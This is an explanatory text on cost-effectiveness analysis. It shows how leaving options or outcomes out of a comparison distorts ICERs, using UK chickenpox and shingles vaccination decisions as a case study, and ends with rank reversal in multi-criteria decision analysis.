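JCVI considers equity as well as the cost-effectiveness threshold. JCVI (2026) recommended a routine dose of meningitis B vaccine at around age 15 for children young enough to have been eligible for the vaccine as babies, because one dose was likely to be cost-effective for them. Older children had not been offered the vaccine as babies and would need two doses. JCVI was uncertain whether vaccinating them would be cost-effective, but strongly supported offering them the vaccine for reasons of equity.

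## How a missing option changes the answer

Leaving an option off the list can mislead a committee in two ways. The missing option may be the best one, or a listed option may look like better value than it is because the analyst compared it with the wrong alternative.

Removing options from the vaccination example shows how much a missing option can matter. C, the newer vaccine, was the best choice from the full list at a threshold of £25,000 per QALY.

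If a study compares only D, which adds a booster to C, with no vaccination, D passes the cost-effectiveness threshold at £19,512 per QALY. A committee that buys D forgoes the extra £1.5 million of net benefit that C would have provided.

If only C is missing, the effect is harder to see. A still costs £10,000 per QALY, and extended dominance still rules out B. E, the newer vaccine on a late schedule, joins the frontier at £26,923 per QALY compared with A, because only C dominated it. E also replaces C as the comparator for D. Moving from E to D costs £2.5 million and gains 80 QALYs, so D's ICER falls from £50,000 to £31,250.

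| Options compared | ICERs on the frontier | Choice at £25,000 | Choice at £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | A £10,000, C £20,000, D £50,000 | C | C |
| All except C | A £10,000, E £26,923, D £31,250 | A | D |
| All except A | C £14,286, D £50,000 | C | C |
| Only D and no vaccination | D £19,512 | D | D |

If C is left out, a committee with a threshold of £25,000 chooses A instead, which spends too little and loses £0.75 million of net benefit. A committee with a threshold of £40,000 chooses D, which spends too much and loses £0.6 million.

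### The wrong neighbour

An option can be compared with the wrong alternative even when the list is complete. Suppose the committee with the £40,000 threshold has all five programmes, but the analyst compares D with A instead of C. D costs £6.0 million more than A and gains 210 more QALYs, which is £28,571 per QALY, so D appears to pass. But that figure averages the good-value step from A to C with the expensive step from C to D.

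ICERs rise along the frontier, so leaving out one frontier option can lower the ICER of a more effective one but never raise it. Such omissions therefore bias the comparison towards expensive programmes.

Net benefit prevents them. At £40,000 per QALY, D's net benefit minus C's is

£40,000 × 60 − £3.0 million = −£0.6 million

The calculation does not involve A, B or E, so adding or removing them cannot change the order of C and D. Some weighted scoring systems lack this property. O'Mahony (2020), in *Does Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Really Need to Abandon the Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio*, argues for keeping ICERs but counts this protection against wrong comparators as an advantage of net benefit.

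Ranking options by net benefit does not show whether the best option has been left out. Without C, D has the highest net benefit, £8.4 million at £40,000 per QALY, and the committee cannot tell from the result that C would have given £9.0 million.

*Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening* (Graves, McKinnon and colleagues, 2005) reanalyses three Australian studies of colorectal cancer screening and finds a real case of an option being compared with the wrong alternative. One of the studies had reported only average ratios, and the incremental ratios contradicted its conclusions.

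### Leaving out "do nothing"

Analysts sometimes leave out the option of doing nothing because no doctor would consider it. A 1999 analysis of screening for Down syndrome in pregnancy tested how this affects the results. It used published costs and effects for four strategies, including no screening, to evaluate a test for the hormone estriol. Extended dominance ruled out two of the four strategies, but when no screening was left out of the comparison, the other three could all be considered cost-effective.

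Invented figures show how this can happen. Three tests have the following costs and effects compared with no screening:

| Test | Cost | QALYs gained | ICER with no screening on the list | ICER without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | £18.0 million | 400 | Ruled out | None (starting point) |
| Better | £23.4 million | 700 | Ruled out | £18,000 |
| Best | £30.0 million | 1,000 | £30,000 | £22,000 |

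The cheapest option on a list is always on the frontier, because there is nothing cheaper to compare it with. If "no screening" is left off the list, the basic test becomes the cheapest option. The basic test is very poor value, so the other two options look good by comparison. A committee with a threshold of £25,000 would then buy the best test, although its net benefit is £5.0 million lower than that of no screening.

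If a health service cannot stop screening, the shorter list is the right one for choosing a test. But the resulting ICERs cannot show that screening is worth its cost.

### When current practice is poor value

Most guidelines ask analysts to compare a new treatment with current practice. Sacristán, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2020), in *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA*, cite a review in which 86% of 29 guidelines recommended this. They warn that a new treatment can look efficient simply because the one it replaces is not. Two of their hypothetical treatments, for different diseases, illustrate the problem:

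| | New treatment | Current treatment | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | $90,000 for 0.8 QALYs | $88,000 for 0.7 QALYs | $20,000 |
| Disease 2 | $30,000 for 0.8 QALYs | $12,000 for 0.7 QALYs | $180,000 |

At a threshold of $50,000 per QALY, the $90,000 treatment passes and the $30,000 treatment fails, although both produce 0.8 QALYs. Sacristán and colleagues suggest also comparing every treatment with a common reference, such as an efficient public health programme. In their example, the reference costs $5,000 and gains 0.25 QALYs. Compared with this reference, the $90,000 treatment costs $154,545 per QALY and fails, while the $30,000 treatment costs $45,455 per QALY and passes.

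Comparing treatments with a common reference is useful for the first disease but misleading for the second. Suppose the costs and QALYs in the table are relative to no treatment. For the first disease, the new treatment has a net benefit of −$50,000 and the current one −$53,000, so switching is a small improvement, but both are much worse value than no treatment. For the second disease, the new treatment has a positive net benefit of $10,000, but the current one has a net benefit of $23,000, so the usual comparison correctly ruled out the new one.

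Putting no treatment, current practice and the new treatment on one list gives the right answer for both diseases. It also shows when the health service should consider withdrawing something it already pays for.

### Missing intervals in cancer screening

Screening studies are especially prone to omissions because analysts can vary the test, the starting and stopping ages and the interval between tests. In *Beware of Kinked Frontiers* (2015), O'Mahony, Naber and colleagues reviewed 30 modelling studies of HPV testing for cervical screening and judged that 21 had probably omitted relevant options, particularly programmes with long intervals between tests.

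Testing every ten years might deliver much of the benefit of testing every three years at a fraction of the cost. If a study leaves out the ten-year interval, its ICER for three-yearly testing includes health gains that the cheaper programme could also have achieved. O'Mahony and colleagues concluded that the ICERs in the 21 studies were probably too low. Five of the 30 studies modelled relevant options only in sensitivity or other side analyses, so the main ICERs were calculated without them.

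Lung screening has the same problem. Fabbro and colleagues found that screening intervals longer than one year can be relevant and warned that leaving out intervals of two years or more could lead to poor policy.

The largest of these reviews covers colorectal cancer. In a doctoral thesis, Lin (2023), in *Strategy Selection and Comparison in the Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Cancer Screening*, examined 80 studies and found both kinds of error:

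- Thirty-eight studies presented ratios against no screening as ICERs, and 27 calculated ICERs against dominated options. Twenty-two did both.
- Only 47 studies included both stool tests and imaging, such as colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.
- Sixty-four studies compared ten or fewer screening programmes. Of the five that compared more than 100, none included both types of test.
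- In 41 studies, every ICER was below the threshold, so a more intensive programme might also have been worth its cost. Only 18 studies had ICERs on both sides of the threshold.

In colorectal screening, the missing programme is often a more intensive one. Lin's example is a Dutch study by Goede and colleagues, which compared 960 stool-test programmes. At a threshold of about €36,000 per life-year, the best was annual testing from age 45 to 80. If the study had left out annual testing, testing every 18 months from age 50 to 80 would have appeared best.

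Many studies leave out annual stool testing. The thesis's second review covers 39 European studies, only 13 of which included it. In all 13, annual testing was the best value, but 25 of the 26 European countries with stool-based programmes test every two years. Some countries may not have enough colonoscopy staff to follow up the extra positive results. A study that includes annual testing can still show how much health is lost because of that shortage.

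### Pneumococcal vaccines and their sponsors

Vaccine studies have shorter lists of options, so omissions are easier to count. *Appropriateness of strategy comparisons in cost-effectiveness analyses of infant pneumococcal vaccination* (Scheffer, Coffeng and O’Mahony, 2023) reviewed 29 studies from high-income countries of vaccination against pneumococcal bacteria, which cause pneumonia and meningitis. The possible options were no vaccination, PCV7, PCV10 and PCV13. The number in each vaccine's name is the number of strains it covers.

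Twenty-one studies omitted a relevant option without justification, and another four had incomplete figures or faulty comparisons. Only four were fully appropriate. Two of these compared all four options, and the other two evaluated PCV7 before the newer vaccines were licensed.

The count of 21 depends heavily on whether leaving out PCV7 is treated as a flaw. Eighteen of the 29 studies left it out, and Scheffer and colleagues did not excuse this because there was little evidence that the newer vaccines dominated PCV7. They did excuse studies that left out the no-vaccination option, because most research had found the vaccines cost-effective in rich countries. A reader who thinks PCV7 was already obsolete would reach a lower count. The five studies that evaluated only one of PCV10 and PCV13 are harder to defend, because published findings conflicted on which was better.

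Drug companies funded 22 of the studies. Among those that compared PCV10 with PCV13, all 11 funded by Pfizer favoured its vaccine, PCV13, and nine of the ten funded by GSK favoured its vaccine, PCV10. This split is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not prove that either company distorted its results. A company may fund studies in countries where it expects its vaccine to do well, or it may not publish unfavourable results. The studies may also have differed in disease rates, costs and type of model, but Scheffer and colleagues did not investigate these differences.

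Scheffer and colleagues think that poor comparisons partly explain why published studies do not consistently favor one vaccine. However, missing options cannot explain why studies that include both PCV10 and PCV13 rank them differently, since the order of two options does not depend on a third. Nearly all the Pfizer-funded studies found that PCV13 cost less and was more effective than PCV10, and most of the GSK-funded studies found the opposite. This disagreement must come from the estimates of cost and effect, so adding PCV7 to every study would not have resolved it.

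Sponsorship was not associated with any of the review's three quality criteria, which were clear reporting, inclusion of relevant options and correct incremental comparisons. There were only seven independent studies, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference. Sponsored studies left out the option of no vaccination more often (16 of 22, against one of seven independent studies), but this omission did not count against them under the review's criteria. A study can therefore meet all three criteria and still depend on estimates that favour its sponsor.

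### How complete the list has to be

Analysts can justifiably leave out a vaccine that has no licence, or one that earlier studies have shown to be dominated, if they give the reason. In the vaccination example, leaving out B and E would not change the choice at any threshold. But analysts have to know that an option is off the frontier before dropping it, and a lower price in another country could put it on the frontier there.

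Complete lists also take a lot of computation to model. Lin tested a method that needs less on a simplified model of cancer screening, in which a full analysis covered 8,161 programmes. The first round ran 144 of them, with starting and stopping ages ten years apart. The second added 53 programmes similar to the most promising ones. The 197 programmes gave a frontier close to the full one in the range that mattered for the decision.

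At a threshold of €30,000 per QALY, the best programme in the first round was a test every six years from age 40 to 70. After the second round, the best programme was a test every seven years from age 45 to 80, which cost about €1.55 million less and gained about 42 fewer QALYs. Choosing the six-year programme instead would therefore have cost roughly €37,000 for each extra QALY.

A team whose transmission model is slow to run could do something similar on a small scale by finding the best option on a short list and adding slightly weaker and stronger versions of it. This would refine the schedules already on the list but would not add a different kind of measure.

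A third defence of short lists is that only options near the threshold matter. O'Mahony (2016), in *Understanding the Policy-Relevant Portion of the Efficient Frontier in Screening Interventions*, uses the term "policy-relevant portion" for the part of the frontier where ICERs are closest to the threshold. A committee with a threshold of £25,000 would make the same choice if the vaccination study left out D.

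The size of the error varied in Lin's model. When cancers were detectable for an average of nine years before causing symptoms, testing every six years from age 37 to 79 had an ICER of €70,950. Leaving out an otherwise identical programme that stopped at 73 reduced this to €58,745. When cancers were detectable for only three years, the same omission barely changed the ICER of the next programme on the frontier, from €52,402 to €52,351, because testing to 79 was an almost identical comparator. Neither error would have made much difference to a decision maker with a threshold below €40,000.

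This defence works only if the analyst knows which threshold readers will use, and readers in other countries may use a different one. An incomplete list can also put the wrong options near the threshold. In the vaccination example, leaving out C makes E's ICER of £26,923 the closest to £25,000, although C is cheaper and more effective than E.

### Checking a published study

A reader can look for missing options without running the model again:

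1. Compare the list with what the country could have bought at the time. It should usually include no programme, current practice and a less intensive version of the recommended option.
2. Look in the sensitivity analyses and appendices for options that are missing from the main table, and add them to it.
3. Recalculate the ICERs from the total costs and QALYs. In Lin's review, 75 of the 80 studies reported both costs and effects as numbers, although some did so for only part of their list.
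4. See whether the ICERs run from below the threshold to above it. If all of them are below, a more intensive option may be missing, and if all are above, a less intensive one may be.
5. Check that similar products have similar schedules. Some colorectal studies tested sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower bowel, every five and every ten years, but colonoscopy only every ten.

A study can pass the fourth check even if it omits the best option. Without C, the ICERs in the vaccination example range from £10,000 to £31,250, which still spans the £25,000 threshold.

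A reader who suspects that a particular option is missing can calculate how many QALYs it would need to gain to match C. At £25,000 per QALY, C's net benefit is £3.75 million, so a missing programme that costs £4.0 million would need to gain (£3.75 million + £4.0 million) ÷ £25,000 = 310 QALYs. That is 40 fewer QALYs than C gains, for £1.0 million less. Someone who knows the available vaccines can probably judge whether a cheaper brand or a schedule with fewer doses could achieve this.

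## How a missing outcome can reverse the advice: chickenpox vaccination in the United Kingdom

Suppose the newer vaccine in the five-option example also causes illness later in life, and this illness costs 100 QALYs. Options C, D and E use the newer vaccine, so each loses 100 QALYs, while A and B lose nothing. At £25,000 per QALY, the net benefits are:

| Option | Later illness left out | Later illness counted |
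|---|---|---|
| A | £3.0 million | £3.0 million |
| B | £2.0 million | £2.0 million |
| C | £3.75 million | £1.25 million |
| E | £2.75 million | £0.25 million |
| None | £0 | £0 |
| D | £2.25 million | −£0.25 million |

A replaces C as the best option, and D is now worse than not vaccinating. C originally led A by 30 QALYs, so any harm above that would also have changed the choice.

When British advisers considered vaccinating children against chickenpox, one possible harm of this kind was that fewer cases in children might lead to more shingles in adults.

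### Why a children's vaccine might cause shingles

After a person recovers from chickenpox, the virus that caused it, varicella zoster, stays dormant in their nerve cells. It can reactivate decades later as shingles, a blistering and often painful rash.

The doctor Edgar Hope-Simpson followed every case of chickenpox and shingles in his practice for 16 years. According to the review *Herpes Zoster Vaccines*, he proposed in 1965 that immunity keeps the virus dormant but declines over time, and that shingles breaks out when immunity falls too low. He thought contact with someone who has chickenpox raises immunity again and so delays shingles. Researchers now call this effect exogenous boosting.

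If Hope-Simpson was right, vaccinating children has good and bad effects at different times. Chickenpox falls within a few years. Adults who had the disease as children are then exposed to the virus less often, so for decades more of them get shingles. When the vaccinated children reach the ages at which shingles is common, they should get less of it than their grandparents did, because most studies suggest that the weakened virus in the vaccine reactivates less often than the natural one.

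Even a modest rise in shingles matters, because a case of shingles is much worse than a case of chickenpox. *The cost-effectiveness of varicella and combined varicella and herpes zoster vaccination programmes* (van Hoek, Melegaro and colleagues, 2012), the main British analysis, put the loss from a child's case of chickenpox at 0.0027 QALYs, or about one day of full health, and the loss from a case of shingles at 0.067 QALYs at age 60 and 0.201 at age 80. One case of shingles at 60 therefore causes about as much health loss as 25 cases of chickenpox in children.

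### What the British models found

An earlier model had suggested that vaccinating infants could do more harm than good. Brisson and Edmunds (2003), in *Varicella vaccination in England and Wales*, estimated that vaccination would cause a net loss of 54,000 discounted QALYs over 80 years. Preventing chickenpox could only improve health, so the loss came entirely from shingles.

An abridged Czech translation of the paper, *Analýza ekonomiky očkování proti varicele* (2003), lists the options that the model compared with no vaccination: routine vaccination of 90% of infants, a first-year campaign for children aged 2–11 who had not had chickenpox, and routine vaccination of 11-year-olds who had not had it. Vaccinating infants would probably make overall health worse if boosting from contact with the virus protected adults for more than ten years.

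Vaccinating 11-year-olds ranked best, at about £18,000 per QALY. It does little to stop the virus spreading among young children, so exposure would still boost adults' immunity. It also prevents the least chickenpox, because most people have had the disease by that age.

Van Hoek and colleagues updated the model with a survey of who meets whom and added a second dose for children and the option of a shingles vaccine for older people. They assumed that 90% of children would get the first dose and 80% the second, and that 70% of people would get the shingles vaccine at age 75. In the model, each boost protected adults completely for 20 years on average, and people who responded to the chickenpox vaccine had a tenth of the usual risk of shingles. The table gives median results compared with no vaccination, over an unlimited period and discounted at 3.5% a year.

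| Option | QALYs gained from less chickenpox | QALYs gained or lost through shingles | Total QALYs gained | Net cost | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doses for children | 52,600 | −41,900 | 10,800 | £379 million | £35,200 |
| Shingles vaccine at 75 | 200 | 26,000 | 26,200 | £507 million | £19,300 |
| Both | 52,700 | −13,100 | 39,600 | £876 million | £22,100 |

The totals and the costs per QALY are derived figures, and they are approximate because medians do not add up or divide exactly.

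If the analysis had counted only chickenpox, the children's programme would have gained 52,600 QALYs for £343 million, or about £6,500 per QALY. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, its net benefit would have been about £709 million. Including shingles lowers the net benefit to −£164 million, so the programme is no longer good value for money at that threshold, although it still improves health slightly overall. In Brisson and Edmunds's model, including shingles also turned the overall health gain into a loss.

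In *Systematic review of models assessing the economic value of routine varicella*, Damm, Ultsch and colleagues (2015) reviewed 38 models from rich countries and also found that childhood vaccination looked worse when the models included its effect on shingles.

Counting shingles cases instead of QALYs would also have hidden the harm. The discounted number of cases is about 6.24 million with or without the children's programme, but the programme increases the QALYs lost to shingles by 41,900. This is probably because vaccinated people avoid mild cases when they are young, while unvaccinated adults have additional, more serious cases in middle and old age.

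The effect on health also depends on the time horizon. Over the first 30 to 50 years, even the combined programme would probably cause a net loss of health. After about 100 years, it gains QALYs, but the median cost per QALY is still above the £20,000–£30,000 range.

To cover an unlimited period, van Hoek and colleagues assumed that the results for year 100 would repeat every year for ever. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a gain of one QALY in every later year is worth

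(1 ÷ 0.035) ÷ 1.035¹⁰⁰ = 0.92 QALYs today

This still matters because the annual gain is large. Without vaccination, shingles causes a loss of about 20,600 QALYs a year in the model. If vaccination eventually prevents 60% of that loss, the gains after year 100 are worth 20,600 × 0.6 × 0.92, or about 11,300 QALYs today. That is more than the children's programme gains in total, so the programme would make health worse overall without the benefits after year 100.

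A lower discount rate gives these distant benefits more weight. When van Hoek and colleagues discounted health at 1.5% and costs at 3.5%, the children's programme cost less than £20,000 per QALY in every simulation, compared with only 41% of simulations when they discounted both at 3.5%. They warned that medicine and society would change enormously over such long periods, and that the model's predictions were likely to be inaccurate.

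Also giving older people a shingles vaccine does not fully offset the increase in shingles from chickenpox vaccination. The increase is largest among middle-aged adults who are too young for the shingles vaccine, and the vaccine then available protected people for only about 7.5 years. Shingles therefore still causes a loss of 13,100 more QALYs under the combined programme than with no vaccination.

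The extra option changes which programme is best. Van Hoek and colleagues cautiously described the combined programme as the optimum after comparing it with the children's programme alone, against which it costs about £17,200 per extra QALY. But on the median figures, extended dominance rules out the children's programme alone, so the combined programme should be compared with the shingles vaccine alone. Adding the children's programme to the shingles vaccine costs about £27,500 per extra QALY, so the shingles vaccine alone is best at a threshold of £20,000 and the combined programme is best at £30,000.

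Judging the combined programme only against no vaccination would hide this, because the good value of one vaccine makes up for the poorer value of the other. A similar argument arose over a Dutch analysis by van Lier, Lugnér and colleagues, *Distribution of Health Effects and Cost-effectiveness of Varicella Vaccination*. They held that making chickenpox vaccination look cost-effective is no reason to introduce a shingles vaccine. *The 'Dynamic' Marriage Between Varicella and Zoster*, a commentary, replies that a shingles vaccine can be worth buying for its own sake, at €29,000–€36,000 per QALY in the Netherlands. Both points are compatible with judging each vaccine by what it adds.

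The 2012 list had a gap of its own. It did not include vaccinating 11-year-olds, the option that had come out best in 2003.

### The first decision

JCVI already had van Hoek's unpublished modelling when it considered the question in 2009. In its *Statement on varicella and herpes zoster vaccines*, the committee rejected both the children's programme and the combined one. It expected more shingles for the first 40 to 60 years, and noted that either programme might become cost-effective only after 80 to 100 years or more. It also worried that some people would first catch chickenpox as adults, including during pregnancy, when the disease is more dangerous.

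The committee recommended a shingles vaccine for people aged 70 to 79, if the price was low enough, and the programme began in 2013. This recommendation fits the median figures at £20,000 per QALY, although the committee based it on a separate study of the shingles vaccine. The committee also promised to review its decision not to recommend chickenpox vaccination as new evidence on the two diseases appeared.

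### New evidence on boosting

Two of the least certain inputs, how long boosting lasts and the risk of shingles in vaccinated people, together explained 47% of the variation in QALYs gained across van Hoek and colleagues' simulations of the combined programme. So better evidence on either could change the advice.

In *Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, Forbes, Douglas and colleagues (2020) used British medical records to measure boosting directly. They found 9,604 adults who had developed shingles and had lived with a child who had chickenpox. They compared each person's risk of shingles after the child's illness with that person's risk at other times, so fixed differences between people, such as sex, could not distort the result. They also adjusted for age, because shingles becomes more common as people get older.

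| Time since the child's chickenpox | Reduction in the adult's risk of shingles |
|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 33% |
| 2 to 5 years | 31% |
| 5 to 10 years | 31% |
| 10 to 20 years | 27% |

As a check, Forbes and colleagues repeated the analysis with children who had gastroenteritis, which should not affect shingles risk, and found no clear reduction in shingles. Boosting therefore looks real and long-lasting, but much weaker than the complete protection assumed in the older models.

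Multiplying each reduction by the length of its period gives the equivalent of about 5.8 years of complete protection over 20 years. The 2012 model's assumption gives 12.6 years over the same period, because some people lose protection early and others keep it beyond year 20. The 2012 model therefore assumed that a single contact with chickenpox gave about twice as much protection as Forbes and colleagues observed.

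Their estimate could be wrong in either direction. Many parents do not take a child with chickenpox to a doctor, so some adults had contacts that the records missed, which would make boosting look weaker than it is. But the recorded cases may have been more severe than average and given a bigger boost, which would exaggerate the effect.

Evidence from other countries also made a large rise in shingles seem less likely. The United States began vaccinating children in 1995 and added a second dose in 2007. According to JCVI (2023), shingles was already becoming more common there before the programme, continued to rise at the same rate afterwards and then levelled off. Forbes and colleagues report that Australia had seen no increase in hospital admissions for shingles. They caution that a rise might take more than 20 years to appear, but the American programme had run for more than 25 years when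 JCVI reviewed the data.

A trend in one country cannot prove that vaccination had no effect, because other things also affect shingles, but it does make a big effect less likely. Sharomi, Xausa and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Impact of Exogenous Boosting and Universal Varicella Vaccination*, projected only a small rise in shingles for England and Wales, peaking after 22 years. Most of that team worked for the vaccine manufacturer Merck.

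### New evidence on chickenpox itself

The burden of chickenpox, the other side of the comparison, changed too. Lopez Bernal, Hobbelen and Amirthalingam (2019), in *Burden of varicella complications in secondary care, England, 2004 to 2017*, counted 61,024 hospital admissions with chickenpox. The patient had a recognised complication in 38% of them. The rate of admissions rose by 25% over the period.

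Hospital records still miss some chickenpox cases, because when a child arrives with a complication such as a skin infection or a stroke, the hospital may record only the complication. For JCVI, the University of Bristol therefore studied children with chickenpox in hospital and at home, including mild cases that no doctor sees. It measured how much quality of life the children and their carers lost, and how many days they missed from nursery and work.

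Lost work can affect the result as much as shingles does. Van Hoek and colleagues followed British guidance and counted only costs to the health service. Kasteng, Scalia Tomba and colleagues (2026) found in *Health Economic Evaluation of Varicella Vaccination Within the Swedish National Vaccination Programme* that vaccinating children in Sweden would save money for society as a whole, mainly because parents would miss less work.

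### The second decision

In November 2023 JCVI recommended vaccinating all children at 12 and 18 months. It still counted shingles, but it had cut its estimate of how long boosting lasts from 20 years to about three, after the University of Cambridge fitted a new model to American data. The committee also tested one and five years. If protection is complete while it lasts, as in the older model, Forbes and colleagues' results imply a duration somewhat longer than three years and much closer to five.

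With the shorter period, the programme was cost-effective and could save money if the vaccine was cheap enough. The vaccine's price now affected the result most, followed by the QALYs lost to each case of chickenpox. The Cambridge analysis was unpublished when JCVI made its recommendation, so outsiders could not check how much each change had contributed.

JCVI also considered that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (MMRV) causes about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 first doses compared with separate injections. These seizures rarely cause lasting harm, and JCVI still preferred MMRV, judging that fewer injections were worth the small extra risk.

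The programme started on 1 January 2026, with a single catch-up dose for some older children, according to Nottingham City Council's *MMRV Vaccination Programme Update*. JCVI had wanted a catch-up because restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic had left more children without immunity. Vaccination reduces the spread of the virus, so without a catch-up dose those children could reach adulthood without being exposed to it.

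In the last year before the programme, 3,037 people under 18 went to hospital with chickenpox in England (Wilkinson, 2026, *Over 3,000 children hospitalised with chickenpox in England in 2025*). The UK Health Security Agency plans to use stored blood samples to follow children's immunity over the long term (UK Health Security Agency, 2026, *Universal varicella vaccination programme in England*).

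### Withholding a vaccine from children

JCVI gave epidemiological and economic reasons for its first decision, but the decision also raised the ethical question of whether it was right to let children go on catching chickenpox partly so that adults would stay immune to shingles.

One can object that this uses children's illness to boost adults' immunity. A doctor would not refuse to treat a sick child because the illness benefited the neighbours. Leaving children unvaccinated does not help them later either, because in the model vaccination also lowers their own risk of shingles in old age. Older adults can also get a shingles vaccine, which is another way to protect at least some of the people at risk.

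A defender of the refusal can reply that vaccine committees routinely credit vaccines with protecting people who never receive them, so they should also count the people whom a programme makes ill. Many of these would have been middle-aged adults too young for the shingles vaccine, and nobody would have asked for their consent. The chickenpox vaccine also remained licensed, and the government declined only to offer it to every child.

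The reply is a good reason to count shingles, but not a basis for deciding how much weight the harm should have. On the 2012 figures, at £20,000 per QALY, the children's programme would have broken even if the committee had given QALYs lost to shingles about 80% of the weight of those gained from preventing chickenpox. A fairly mild preference for protecting children would therefore have been enough for approval, provided the committee also counted benefits more than a century away. If it had counted only the first 50 years, the weight on shingles would have had to be lower, because most of the eventual fall in shingles would come later.

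## Weighing outcomes that have no common unit

British advisers could at least measure chickenpox and shingles in the same unit, the QALY. But QALYs leave out lost school days, public fear of a disease, and the unfairness of a programme whose side effects fall mostly on one group. If a committee cares about such outcomes, its analysts can show them in separate columns, calculate how much of one outcome people give up to gain more of another, or score every outcome and add up the weighted scores.

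Separate columns require the least agreement, because nobody has to say what a school day is worth. They suit a table with a few options and three or four outcomes. With seven options and ten outcomes, members have to compare 70 figures. They will still weight the outcomes in their heads, where nobody can check whether they did it consistently.

### Extra harm for each extra benefit

A ratio can help when the choice trades one benefit against one harm. In this invented example, a town with 20,000 pupils is considering closing its schools during an epidemic.

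| Option | Deaths averted | School days lost per pupil | Total school days lost | Extra days lost per extra death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay open | 0 | 0 | 0 | None (starting point) |
| Close for two weeks | 40 | 10 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Teach part-time for eight weeks | 50 | 20 | 400,000 | Ruled out |
| Close for five weeks | 70 | 25 | 500,000 | 10,000 |

The last column works like an ICER, with school days in place of money. Moving from the two-week closure to part-time teaching loses 20,000 school days per extra death averted, and moving from there to the five-week closure loses only 5,000, so extended dominance rules out part-time teaching. The committee then has to decide whether it would give up 10,000 school days to avert one more death. In England, where the school year has 190 days, that equals about 53 children each missing a year.

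An analyst who rules out part-time teaching assumes that every lost day does the same harm. If pupils fall behind faster when they are away for weeks at a stretch, part-time teaching could be the best choice and should stay in the table.

*Building A Bayesian Decision Support System for Evaluating COVID-19 Countermeasure Strategies* (Strong, Shenvi and colleagues, 2021) draws a frontier of this kind for 15 ways of controlling COVID-19 in the United Kingdom. The strategies differed in how early restrictions began, whether they included a full lockdown and how soon it eased. The paper uses a simple 40-week simulation to plot life-years lost to poverty against life-years lost to COVID-19 and delayed cancer diagnoses. Strategies that never eased a lockdown did worse on both measures than strategies that eased it quickly, so no choice of weights would rank them higher.

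With equal weights, the strategies without a full lockdown did best. Lockdown was better only if a life-year lost to COVID-19 or cancer counted at least 2.58 times as much as one lost to poverty. Since all three outcomes were measured in life-years, anyone who prefers lockdown on these figures has to explain why a year lost to poverty matters less.

They could also dispute the figures. Strong and colleagues assumed that 8.8 years of poverty are as bad as one lost year of life. If the right number were about 23, the two kinds of strategy would tie at equal weights. The study was only an illustration, and its model left out the effects of overwhelmed hospitals. Including them would probably have favoured lockdown.

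### Scores and weights

With three or more outcomes, one ratio is no longer enough. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) combines any number of outcomes into one total:

total score of option *a* = *w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*)

Each *v* is the option's score on one outcome, and each *w* is that outcome's weight. The weights add up to 1. To put different units on the same scale, analysts often give the worst result on the list a score of 0 and the best a score of 1:

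*v* = (option's result − worst result) ÷ (best result − worst result)

Suppose a committee is choosing between two programmes and gives deaths a weight of 0.6 and savings a weight of 0.4.

| Option | Deaths averted | Money saved | Score for deaths | Score for savings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | £40 million | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Y | 80 | £60 million | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Swing weighting is a sound way to get these weights. The committee imagines a programme with the worst result in both columns, 80 deaths averted and £40 million saved. It then decides which improvement, or swing, it would rather have, 20 more deaths averted or £20 million more saved. If it prefers the first, that swing gets 100 points, and if it values the second two-thirds as much, the second gets 67. Dividing each score by the total of 167 gives weights of 0.6 for deaths averted and 0.4 for savings.

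A swing weight therefore applies to a particular range of results. If two options differ by one death and £50 million, a committee could reasonably give the savings more weight, even though most people would say that lives matter more than money in general.

The weights also imply a price for averting a death, even if the committee chose MCDA to avoid setting one. If averting 20 deaths is worth 1.5 times as much as saving £20 million, averting one death is worth £1.5 million.

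### A bad option that changes the winner

Now someone adds option Z, which averts no deaths and saves £50 million. It is worse than Y on both outcomes, so nobody should choose it. But it stretches the scale for deaths, which now runs from 0 to 100 instead of from 80 to 100. Y's score for deaths rises from 0 to 0.8, and its total becomes

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88

X still scores 0.60, so Y now wins. Nothing about X or Y has changed.

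Keeping the old weights would be a mistake. The weight of 0.6 was for a swing of 20 deaths, and the swing is now 100 deaths, five times as large, while the range for savings hasn't changed. The weights should therefore be in the ratio 5 × 0.6 to 0.4, or 3.0 to 0.4. Scaled to add up to 1, they are about 0.88 for deaths and 0.12 for savings.

| Option | Total without Z | Total with Z and the old weights | Total with Z and the adjusted weights |
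|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Z | Not on the list | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With the old weights, adding Z cuts the implied value of averting a death from £1.5 million to £0.3 million, although nobody on the committee has changed their mind. Net benefit never has this problem because it uses a fixed value for each death averted. If the committee had set that value at £1.5 million, X would be worth £190 million and Y £180 million, with or without Z.

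Decision theorists call such a change of order "rank reversal". It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle that requires the order of two options to stay the same when a third is added or removed. The US Institute of Medicine's *Ranking Vaccines* (2012) illustrates the principle with vaccines against tuberculosis and malaria. If a dengue vaccine becomes available, it may rank above or below either of them, but it should not change which of the two ranks higher.

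Analysts can preserve the ranking of the options by adjusting the weights whenever a scale's range changes. They can also fix the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0 and 200 deaths averted, and ask for weights that apply to that range.

### The dispute over the analytic hierarchy process

The longest argument about rank reversal concerns the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty of the University of Pittsburgh developed. Users compare options two at a time on each criterion and rate how much better one is on a scale up to 9. The software turns these ratings into scores that add up to 1 on each criterion. A new option takes a share of that total, so the existing options' scores shrink, more on some criteria than on others.

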